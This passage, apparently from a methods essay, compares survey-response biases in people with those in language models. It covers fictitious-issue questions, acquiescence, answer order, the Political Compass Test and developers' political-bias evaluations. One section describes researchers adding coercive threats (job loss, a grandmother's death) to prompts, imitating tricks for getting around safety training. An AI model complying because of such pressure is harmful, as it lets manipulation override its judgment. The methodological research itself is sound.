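In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published the best-known test of this kind. They asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, and 33 per cent took a side (Smith 1981, *Nonattitudes*). Schuman and Presser got similar figures, 26 to 31 per cent, with two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have known them. In one of Bishop's experiments, adding the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24 to 4 per cent (HuffPost, *Beware*). Most people who would otherwise have invented an opinion evidently preferred to admit they had none when the list of answers made that easy.

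Smith distinguishes three ways in which people come to answer such questions. Some confuse the invented thing with a real one, though this seems to be rare. Others infer a meaning from the words. For example, many respondents took the Monetary Control Act, an obscure bill about bank regulation, for a measure against inflation, and supported it because they opposed inflation. Such people are using attitudes they really hold, so they might well answer consistently over time. The rest pick an answer blindly to avoid saying "don't know".

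The wording of a question about an invented law can show what people base their guesses on. In 2013 HuffPost and the pollster YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with people who wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 85 per cent chose "unsure", one of the listed answers. Other respondents were told who wanted the repeal, which gave them a reason to take a side even though they knew nothing about the law. When the question named President Obama, 39 per cent of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3 per cent of Democrats. When it named Republicans in Congress, 28 per cent of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4 per cent of Republicans.

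Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that YouGov's British version found 9 per cent for repeal and 9 per cent against. The even split could come from people answering at random, or equally from two groups who drew opposite conclusions from the Act's name.

Answers to an invented question don't show how many answers to a real question are guesses, since people may be more or less willing to guess about the minimum wage than about an unfamiliar law. They also reflect more than ignorance. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010), a British study, found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a non-existent policy. The link was stronger when the interviewer had asked about their interest first, perhaps because they then wanted to live up to their answer. People who knew more about politics were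 less likely to give an opinion on the policy.

### Models choosing between imaginary cities

Language models also state preferences about things that do not exist. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a model make up 199 city names. They then asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which of two cities they preferred. Each model compared each pair a hundred times, in both orders for each of fifty wordings of the question.

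The models chose the longer of two city names less than 43 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. They also tended to prefer names that start with a vowel and names with soft sounds, like those in the invented word "bouba". GPT-5 Mini chose the city listed first only 39 per cent of the time. Changes in wording that look trivial to a human reader strengthened some of these tendencies and weakened others.

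The choices were systematic, but they cannot have reflected anything about the cities, so the experiment measured q in the general formula. The models may have been judging the names, which did exist, and preferring a short name is a legitimate preference. People who judged the Monetary Control Act by its name were doing something similar. It would be a mistake, though, to read either result as an opinion about the city or the law.

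Models do not always lean to one side when the options are meaningless. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) had models choose between two last words for a passage, the original and an alternative. With text from Wikipedia or the news, they almost always chose the original. With random strings of words, they showed no preference when asked directly, but the probabilities they assigned to the words still leaned slightly towards the alternative. The researchers attribute this to the alternative being a more common word.

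Researchers can make an invented question stricter by specifying the right preference. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models about two made-up currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth the same. The prompt added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is true of any two equal currencies and is no evidence that people like either one better. A model that values one currency more has therefore made an error, whereas nobody can say which imaginary city a model should prefer. GPT-4o failed to pick an option in 3.5 per cent of cases, and the researchers scored these as halfway between the two options.

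Bishop's question would be a poor test for a current model, because its training data probably includes decades of articles about the Public Affairs Act. A newly invented law avoids that problem, but a model that declines to judge it may be doing so because it was trained to avoid politics, not because it lacks information about the law. Asking about a real law on the same subject would help separate these explanations. A model that declines to judge only the invented law is probably responding to its lack of information, while one that declines to judge both may be following its training.

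## Agree-or-disagree questions and the order of answers

People who answer without an opinion can favour a particular word, as well as moderate answers. Acquiescence is the tendency to favour "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10 per cent. Language models can favour "yes" or "no", depending on the model and the wording, and the order of the listed answers also affects their choices.

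### Yes-sayers and conspiracy theories

Many surveys measure belief in conspiracy theories by asking people whether a statement is true, which encourages acquiescence. Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected 2025) measured the effect of this bias in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions about rumours, facts and political beliefs. For each question, they randomly showed respondents either the original statement or its opposite, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump".

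Anyone who believes the first statement should reject the second, so both versions should find the same share of believers. On 52 of the 53 questions, the original version found more. Some of the gaps were very large:

| Statement | Accepted the statement (per cent) | Rejected its opposite (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64 | 22 |
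| Trump refused to say at the third debate whether he would concede | 53 | 32 |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80 | 52 |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24 | 12 |

Some pairs were not exact opposites, but the gap was at least as large on the 35 questions where the opposite was clear-cut. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the gap.

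Yes-sayers distort the results most when few people hold a belief. Suppose 5 per cent of the public think the Moon landings were staged, and 10 per cent, who hold this belief as often as anyone else, say "true" to everything. If the survey statement is that the landings were staged, 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 per cent will agree. If the statement is that they were real, only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 per cent will reject it. The first figure comes from the general guessing formula from the eight-policy survey, with q equal to 1.

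Hill and Roberts recommend asking both versions and generally combining the results, here by averaging them. That gives 9.5 per cent, still nearly twice the true figure, because averaging amounts to assuming that half of the yes-sayers hold the belief. If they hold it as often as everyone else, a better correction is to divide the lower result, 4.5 per cent, by the share of respondents who are not yes-sayers. The 10-point gap between the versions is the share of yes-sayers, so dividing by the remaining 90 per cent gives the true 5 per cent. For the question about the FBI director, averaging gives 43 per cent and this method 38. Researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, and Hill and Roberts advise them to publish the results of both versions as well as the combined estimate.

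Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated part of the experiment in 2025. The average gap was 12 points on the online platform Hill and Roberts had used, compared with 15 in the original data, and only 5 points on a more carefully run panel. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from people who clicked "true" without reading, some of whom may also have lied about themselves.

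Such respondents can also create false differences between groups. Hill and Roberts first reported that acquiescence was most common among less educated people, but their data listed −3105, the platform's code for "none of the above", as the education level of 14 respondents. Without those 14, people with postgraduate degrees seemed most prone to it. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern on the original platform but no link with education on the better panel.

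In 1981, Schuman and Presser discussed three explanations for acquiescence. Agreeing may be part of some people's character, a sign of deference to a higher-status interviewer, or what people do when they don't know what to say. Deference to an interviewer cannot fully explain acquiescence, since the gap also appears online. The third explanation resembles satisficing, and it predicts that a "not sure" option will reduce acquiescence by giving people another easy answer. Cruz and colleagues offered this option to a random half of their respondents. On the better panel, the gap seemed to be largest among those who had it.

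### Five survey effects in nine models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, looked for acquiescence and four other human response effects in language models. They took opinion questions from Pew, changed the form of each one, and put both forms to nine models fifty times. Three of the models were base versions of Llama 2, which had only learned to continue text. The other six, including two versions of GPT-3.5, had received further training to follow instructions. The table counts the models whose answers shifted significantly in the same direction as people's, or in the opposite one:

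| Change to the question | Effect on people | Same direction | Opposite | No significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wouldn't you agree that...?" replaces a choice between two sides | They choose the suggested side more | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Forbid" replaces "allow" | They are less willing to forbid something than to say it should not be allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The list of answers is reversed | They favour answers near the top | 3 | 4 | 2 |
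| "Don't know" joins a scale with a middle answer | Some leave the middle answer | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| The middle answer disappears | They move to the mild answers beside it | 6 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, six models moved towards the suggested answer by 2 to 19 percentage points, which looks like acquiescence. But the models also reacted to misspellings, which hardly affect people. One kind of misspelling changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first answer by 29 points, while the "wouldn't you agree" wording changed it by 6. When a model is that sensitive to spelling, a small shift towards agreement is weak evidence of a human-like habit.

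The effect is much stronger in the "forbid" row. If a model answers consistently, its rates of "yes" to allowing something and "yes" to forbidding it should add up to about 100 per cent. For the three base models, they added up to between 142 and 160 per cent. "Yes" was always answer A, so this may reflect a bias towards the letter rather than the word. Most of the models with further training showed no significant shift on these questions.

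Adding a "don't know" option had little effect in most models. In the five that shifted in the same direction as people, the share of middle answers fell by only 2 to 4 points, while in GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose by 12. Offering an opt-out therefore did not reliably separate neutral answers from the lack of an opinion, at least in these early models.

### Separating a pull towards "no" from an opinion

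Adding up the answers to opposite questions also helps estimate how often a model gives the same answer regardless of the question. Suppose a model says "no" 70 per cent of the time when asked "Do you agree?" and 60 per cent of the time when asked "Do you disagree?" about the same statement. The first result suggests that it agrees 30 per cent of the time, and the second suggests 60 per cent. Let b be the probability that the model says "no" regardless of the question, and a the probability that it agrees when it responds to the content.

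1. The model says "no" to "Do you agree?" either because of the pull or because it disagrees: b + (1 − b)(1 − a) = 0.7.
2. It says "no" to "Do you disagree?" either because of the pull or because it agrees: b + (1 − b)a = 0.6.
3. Adding the two equations cancels the opinion and leaves 1 + b = 1.3, so b = 0.3.
4. Putting this into the second equation gives 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.7a, so a is about 0.43.

The model therefore agrees about 43 per cent of the time once the pull is removed. If the two rates of "no" add up to less than 100 per cent, the pull is towards "yes", and its strength equals the shortfall.

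Braun's study provides data for this calculation. He gave five models passages from legal texts with questions that had right answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Each question came in a neutral form that named both answers and in four yes-or-no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". The study used 37,975 variations in English, German and Polish, compared with 176 pairs of questions in the earlier test of acquiescence by Tjuatja and colleagues.

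In English, all five models gave the second answer more often when it was changed to "no", with increases of 31 to 203 per cent for a plain yes-or-no question. Braun also reports that four of the five models answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. He concludes that the models favoured the word "no" itself. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

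His English counts do not bear this out for the "disagree" questions. The table turns them into percentages, with A standing for the answer that the neutral question named first:

| Model | Chose A in the neutral form | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of the two "no" rates, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 33 | 41 | 74 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80 | 58 | 22 | 80 |
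| Gemma-2-27B | 88 | 25 | 47 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 58 | 43 | 102 |

For four of the models the sum is well below 100 per cent, which points to a pull towards "yes" of 20 to 30 per cent. GPT-4o shows almost no pull either way. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared every "no" with how often the model chose the second answer, B, in the neutral form. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing A. Llama-3.1-8B chose A 86 per cent of the time in the neutral form, so if its answers were consistent it would also have said "no" to "Do you disagree?" 86 per cent of the time, but it did so only 41 per cent of the time.

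All five models chose A less often with either wording than with the neutral form. This may be because the neutral question always named A first and the models favoured whichever answer came first. They may also have sometimes misread "disagree". The calculation with a and b cannot rule out such misreading, because it assumes that the model understands both questions.

### Yes and no in newer models

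Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short logic questions. For example, if somebody will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be there? They measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" was right minus its accuracy on questions where "no" was right. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1. If a model is otherwise equally good at both kinds of question, the size of this score equals b in the calculation above.

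Fifteen of the models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", so the direction varies by model. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored +0.73 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 +0.10, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and these models might do better with it.

A single score can also hide which questions produce the bias. On questions without a negation, Opus 4.7 was right 89 per cent of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 87 per cent when it was "no", so it had little bias. On questions with a negation ("Is it false that...?"), those figures were 25 and 76 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards "no" even on questions without a negation, where it was right 67 per cent of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 89 per cent when it was "no".

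The same problem can affect moral advice. If someone who has caught a colleague cheating asks a chatbot either "Should I report her?" or "Should I keep quiet?", a chatbot that says "no" to both questions has recommended opposite actions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found this kind of tendency in every model tested except GPT-4o, but not in people. It also appeared in more realistic dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

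Asking only one version of each question would have hidden the yes–no bias, because the models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. A "no" to "Should I report her?" could come from a bias toward "no" or a preference for inaction. As 404 Media reported, the paper suggests that companies introduce the yes–no bias when they train models to behave well. The Llama 2 results also suggest that further training changes how a model uses "yes" and "no", since the base models strongly preferred "yes" on the "forbid" questions and the chat versions did not.

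### The order of the answers

Questions that list their answers avoid "yes" and "no", but models can then favour a particular letter or place in the list. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They read the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. All the models showed a substantial bias related to the letter A, especially the smaller ones.

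The paper illustrates this with the question of whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as answer A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, so "yes" gets 88 per cent after rescaling. With "no" as answer A, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, and "yes" gets 16 per cent. Averaging the two orders gives 52 per cent, close to an even split, although the model strongly favoured answer A in both.

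After the researchers averaged over all orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, the closest match to the American population, gave answers nearer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. This undermines some earlier claims about whose opinions models share, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group of people is most evenly divided.

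Census questions are an extreme case, though. They ask about "this person" without describing anyone, so a model has little to base an answer on. An even spread is a reasonable response to a question about the sex of an unknown person.

Later models answer more consistently when they have statements to compare. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models to rank sets of three statements by how well each described them, and showed every set in all six possible orders. For each pair of statements, they calculated how often the model put the same one ahead. A model that always ranked the statements in the order shown would score 0.5, and random rankings would score about 0.66. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.86, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.92, so GPT-4o reversed its usual ranking of a pair about one time in thirteen.

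Order matters more when the options are about equally good, as in GPT-5 Mini's comparisons of imaginary cities. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, but it also makes a model that always picks the first answer look indifferent. Researchers have disagreed about this effect of averaging in GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country.

### Remedies and their costs

Reversing the wording of a question is the easiest remedy for acquiescence, and comparing answers to the two versions shows how large the bias is. The reversed question must be easy to understand, however. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" with the same questions using "not correct" or "not valid". Opus 4.7 got 78 per cent right with the first wording and 21 per cent with the second. A question that begins "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and the model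 answered "yes" 66 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. A researcher who reversed a question by adding "not" might mistake this confusion for acquiescence. Using a word with the opposite meaning, such as "denied" instead of "confirmed", avoids the problem.

Asking respondents to choose between two opposing claims removes the option of simply agreeing. The American National Election Studies now show respondents a claim and its opposite, ask which is more likely to be true, and then ask how confident they are. Cruz and colleagues prefer this approach in most cases. Answers may again depend on which claim comes first, so researchers should swap the two claims for a random half of the sample, or show a model both orders. The confidence question also lets people indicate that they have no real opinion.

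Personality tests need a further precaution because some answers make a better impression than others. On an ordinary rating scale, a job applicant can claim to be both hard-working and kind. A forced choice between two equally attractive statements prevents this. Studies of people show that such tests reduce faking, especially when the result matters. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) points out that the advantage depends on how researchers score the answers. If they just award points for each rank, one statement can gain points only when another loses them, so the scores show which traits are strongest within one respondent but not whether one respondent has more of a trait than another. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, solves this problem by estimating the strength of each trait from the whole pattern of choices.

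Li and colleagues used simple rank points. They had the models rate the social desirability of 120 personality statements, then grouped statements with similar ratings into the sets of three. They also gave the models the same statements one at a time, with a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's scores for a trait on this scale differed by an average of almost two points depending on whether the statements described the trait or its opposite. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was nearly five points. Acquiescence could explain these differences, although the researchers' measure does not show the direction of the gaps.

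Li and colleagues conclude that the forced-choice test is more consistent, but they measured consistency differently for each format. For the scale, they checked whether opposite statements led to the same score. For the rankings, they checked whether changing the order of the statements changed the result. A model could pass the second check easily and still fail the first, so we can't tell from the two figures which format is more reliable.

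The rankings also removed the scale's midpoint, "neutral or not relevant", which combined a neutral answer with an opt-out. When a model ranked all three statements equally, the researchers made it answer again until it gave a proper ranking. Losing the midpoint may have affected the results for extraversion, where the models scored low to moderate on the scale and much lower in the rankings. The researchers suggest that the scale inflated these scores because sociability is socially desirable. But a model could also have marked a statement about enjoying parties as not relevant on the scale, while in a ranking it had to place that statement above or below the others.

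Asking respondents to choose between two sides thus removes acquiescence. Researchers who use this format usually remove the option to decline as well, but they don't have to. The General Social Survey's question about the courts named both sides and gave half of the sample a way to decline. Researchers can also offer a model two sides and a way to decline, and ask the question with the sides in both orders.

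## The Political Compass Test, forced and unforced

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions about the economy, society, religion and sex. Each proposition gives only one side of an issue, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no option to decline. The website uses their answers to place them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

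*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the twelve studies that had given the test to language models by February 2024. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. One study described this as giving the model the freedom to show its inherent biases. The other two let models write more freely and used software to sort the text into agreement and disagreement. All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5. Only three checked whether changes to the prompt or the questions affected the results.

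### Ten models without an instruction to choose

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four answers without telling them to pick one. They counted a reply as valid if it chose a single answer. Then they tried four instructions of increasing force. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the next added that it had to pick one of the four options. The third said the user would otherwise lose their job, and the last added that the user's grandmother would also die. These threats imitate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

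| Model | Valid answers with no instruction to choose (per cent) | Effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0 | Still few or no valid answers |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0 and 1.6 | At least 80.6 per cent valid |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | The mildest worked best |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5 to 45.2 | Complied with plain instructions but not with threats |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0 | The mildest worked best |
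| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8 | 100 per cent valid |

The wording of the instruction therefore affects which models a study can include. A researcher who used threats would have lost most of Llama 2's answers, and no wording worked on GPT-4.

Many of the invalid replies argued for one or both sides instead of refusing to answer. Two of the researchers read 100 invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95, the model stressed that it could not have an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Yet 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side, while only 6 refused to answer. Some of the 22 were probably substantive answers that lacked only a label, and a study that counted every invalid reply as declining to answer would misclassify them.

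### How far the forced answers moved

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, researchers cannot infer its political values from the side it takes. The experiments on people suggest that this is too strict as a general rule, since many people who declined at first had a leaning that showed up when an interviewer pressed them. If a model has such a leaning, its forced answers should at least stay the same when the wording changes slightly.

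The researchers tested this on Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5, the two models that complied most. They reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". When they asked Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions instead of for its "perspective", its economic score moved left, from −3.6 to −6.0, and its social score became less libertarian, moving from −5.2 to −3.5. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than the website's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, but both models stayed on the left and libertarian side throughout.

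GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts and disagreed when asked for its view. GPT-3.5 never switched sides on the other 39 propositions, and Mistral never did on the other 48. If the models had picked sides by coin flip, all ten answers to a proposition would match only about once in 500 tries. The forced answers as a whole were therefore not random, though a model that agreed with everything would also never switch sides.

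In the last experiment, the same two models answered in free text instead of choosing from the four answers. They had to write, for instance, a blog post giving their opinion of each proposition. The models were still told to take a clear stance, so the choice was still forced. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in the essays on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23, while neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition.

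Such a one-sided pattern looks like acquiescence in the multiple-choice version. A study by Hartmann and colleagues, one of the twelve in the review, had already found that GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on a version of the test with negated propositions. But the essays may have been biased too. In a sample of 200 that the researchers read, 79 per cent disagreed with the proposition. Many of the test's propositions are sweeping, and a writer with several paragraphs to fill can easily find something wrong with them.

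Röttger and colleagues also report that the essays were generally further to the right and more libertarian. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions went from left to right, and most of those on social propositions went from authoritarian to libertarian. But if every change was from "agree" to "disagree", its political direction depended entirely on how the proposition was worded. Disagreeing with a left-wing proposition counts as a move to the right, even if the model is just disagreeing more often. Essays on the reversed propositions could have shown whether the model's politics had changed or it was only disagreeing more.

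### Newer models and harder choices

These were the models of January 2024, and later ones differ widely. *MillStone* (2025) explicitly asked models to take a stance on disputed issues. Claude Opus 4 often refused, while the others rarely did. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write texts on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign, using neutral prompts that did not ask for a stance. No model refused most requests on any issue. GPT mostly wrote balanced text on 77 issues, compared with 31 for Claude and 11 for DeepSeek. On 50 issues, most of Grok's texts were exclusively supportive.

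How often a model declines can also depend on the topic and the kind of user asking. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers posed as different kinds of user and asked models about climate change. One model took a position in at least 96 per cent of its answers to most users but in 52 to 58 per cent of its answers to climate sceptics. No model refused to answer any user's questions about Nazism.

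*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, July 2026) seems to contradict the earlier picture of models that avoid taking sides. Nikolaev asked models about policies that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power, which France still uses and Germany has abandoned. Each question named two opposing positions, and the model answered on a five-point scale running from support for one to support for the other. The midpoint meant indifference, and there was no way to support both. Both large and small models rarely chose the midpoint. Their answers were often inconsistent when the two positions swapped places, but where models did take a stance, they largely agreed with one another.

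The results differ partly because Röttger and colleagues counted replies outside the list of answers, while Nikolaev counted choices of a neutral option within it. Suppose a model would normally reply that nuclear power suits some countries and not others. The five-point scale has no "depends" answer, so the model may pick a side to fit the format. In free text, it would give arguments for both sides, as most of the invalid replies did in 2024.

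Picking a side is also weak evidence that a model holds that view. A model that always supports whichever position comes first will never choose the midpoint, and it will contradict itself whenever the order is reversed. Nikolaev's finding that models were rarely neutral but often inconsistent is therefore close to what Röttger and colleagues found when they forced models to answer.

The task alone can make this difference. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that, on topics without a consensus, models could give nuanced open answers but tended to take a side when acting as judges or debaters. Changes in training between 2024 and 2026 may also have contributed, but they cannot have made every model more likely to answer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused most of the Smartvote questions in Barmettler's study.

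The format less easily explains the agreement between models. If the models still agree when the order of the options is reversed, a preference for the first option cannot have produced the agreement. *MillStone* also reports that the models it tested agreed almost unanimously on about a quarter of the issues. The models may have learned the same leanings from similar training text.

### How developers measure political bias

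Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses multiple choice in the political-bias tests that they have described in most detail. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names the Political Compass Test as an example of an approach that covers only a narrow slice of everyday use. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions instead. They cover 100 topics, each with five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The model answers in its own words, and GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

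- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier ones, whose worst overall score was 0.138. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, especially the liberal ones. The scale has no clear zero, because even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but that figure must depend on how high a reply has to score to be counted.

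Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposite political sides, for example by asking for a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models ran with different settings, and GPT-5 had no system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation). These differences can affect the scores.

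Anthropic evaluates its models for political bias before each launch, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It reports scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

The Political Compass Test measures which side a model takes, while OpenAI's test counts taking any side as bias, along with unjustified refusals. The ideal reply is full and balanced, which the Political Compass Test's answer options don't allow. Anthropic has trained its models to discuss controversial topics without taking sides, so its test checks whether this training works in ordinary use. A model could pass and still lean heavily to the left or right when a user insists on a one-word answer. Users do sometimes insist, so the forced result also matters, as long as nobody mistakes it for the model's usual behaviour.

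### Someone has to read the text

Survey researchers value open-ended questions because respondents can raise points the questionnaire's author never thought of and can't guess from a list of answers. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to language models that simulate people. They reviewed 53 such studies and found only four that relied mainly on free text. Röttger and colleagues stress another reason to use open-ended questions when studying a model's own views, which is that users ask for help with an essay or an argument far more often than they give a model a questionnaire.

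A person or a model must then code the essays, that is, sort them into categories. When Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, it matched human readers in at least 99 per cent of cases. But these essays were easy to code, since their prompts required a clear stance and 95 per cent of them took one. The human readers disagreed with each other on only 5 of 200. Two readers disagreed on 18 of the 100 invalid replies from unforced models, and in 10 of those cases only one reader saw a refusal.

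*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared multiple-choice questions about politicians' posts with requests to respond to or comment on them. The results were often inconsistent. Some open replies avoided taking a stance or said that the post gave too little context, and others addressed a side issue. In 7 of 90 cases examined, the model had judged the person or group in the post instead of the policy, which a coder who records only "for" or "against" will miss.

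Even replies to closed questions can be hard to sort. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) found that simple text matching did better than the small models they had trained for the job, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. This may be because Stroligo and colleagues trained their models largely on invented replies built from templates. Both of their methods put refusals and replies that name two answers into a single "none" category, which hides why the answer is missing.

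Coding errors can also create differences in measured support between models. Suppose one model writes balanced text 80 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, and the coder mistakes one in ten balanced texts for support. This adds 8 points to the first model's measured support and 1 point to the second's, so the error creates more apparent bias in the more balanced model.

Developers mostly use another model to grade the replies. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. This shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only observed that the issue was complex, without doing what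 the user had asked. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. The graders differed most over Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. They disagreed about how to treat an evasive answer, a difficulty that an opt-out option also raises in a survey.

Human judges can rate models less favorably. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Users' own politics influence their judgments, but users are also the people a slanted answer would affect.

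Open prompts need checking as well, because a one-sided reply may only reflect a one-sided request. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) includes a useful rule that a prompt takes a side if a cooperative chatbot would produce one-sided text by simply doing what the prompt asked. A request for an essay on how immigration harms the economy takes a side, and so does a question about "the climate hoax".

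### What closed questions do better

A closed test makes it easy to compare many models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison", while acknowledging that it misses much of what a model would say in open text. The paper also cites evidence that models lean the same way on several political tests. This is only partly reassuring, because tests that share the agree/disagree format can share its errors.

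Closed questions also allow comparisons with people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 questions that American voters had answered in a large election survey. It found that models were about as consistent in their ideology as the best-informed and most partisan voters. Making the same comparison with essays would require thousands of voters to write them too.

The comparison still depends on how researchers combine the answers. On a single left–right scale, most models in that study looked moderate next to members of Congress. When the study used two scales, they scored as more liberal on civil rights and social justice than most Democratic members. Most of the models gave strongly partisan answers on individual issues, which can cancel out in an average. Closed questions at least let another researcher redo the calculation from the original answers.

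Finally, a closed question makes sure that every respondent addresses the same point. If researchers asked people an open question about how the government should improve public health, few would mention a tax on sugary drinks, but that would not mean the others opposed it. Similarly, a model that leaves the tax out of an essay on public health has not taken a position on it. To learn the model's position, researchers have to ask about the tax directly, and they can still offer a neutral option and a way to decline.

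Ma and colleagues note that survey researchers have long used open and closed questions to complement each other. When a person answers both, the first question can influence the answer to the second. A researcher can ask a model each question in a new conversation, so a difference between the answers cannot come from the model's memory of its earlier answer.

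## GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, reported in *Utility Engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They calculated that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Of the eleven countries they compared, Nigeria, Pakistan and India ranked highest and the United States lowest. The model had to choose "A" or "B" each time and could not answer that the lives were worth the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) offered GPT-4o a neutral option, and it chose that option every time.

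### From "A" or "B" to an exchange rate

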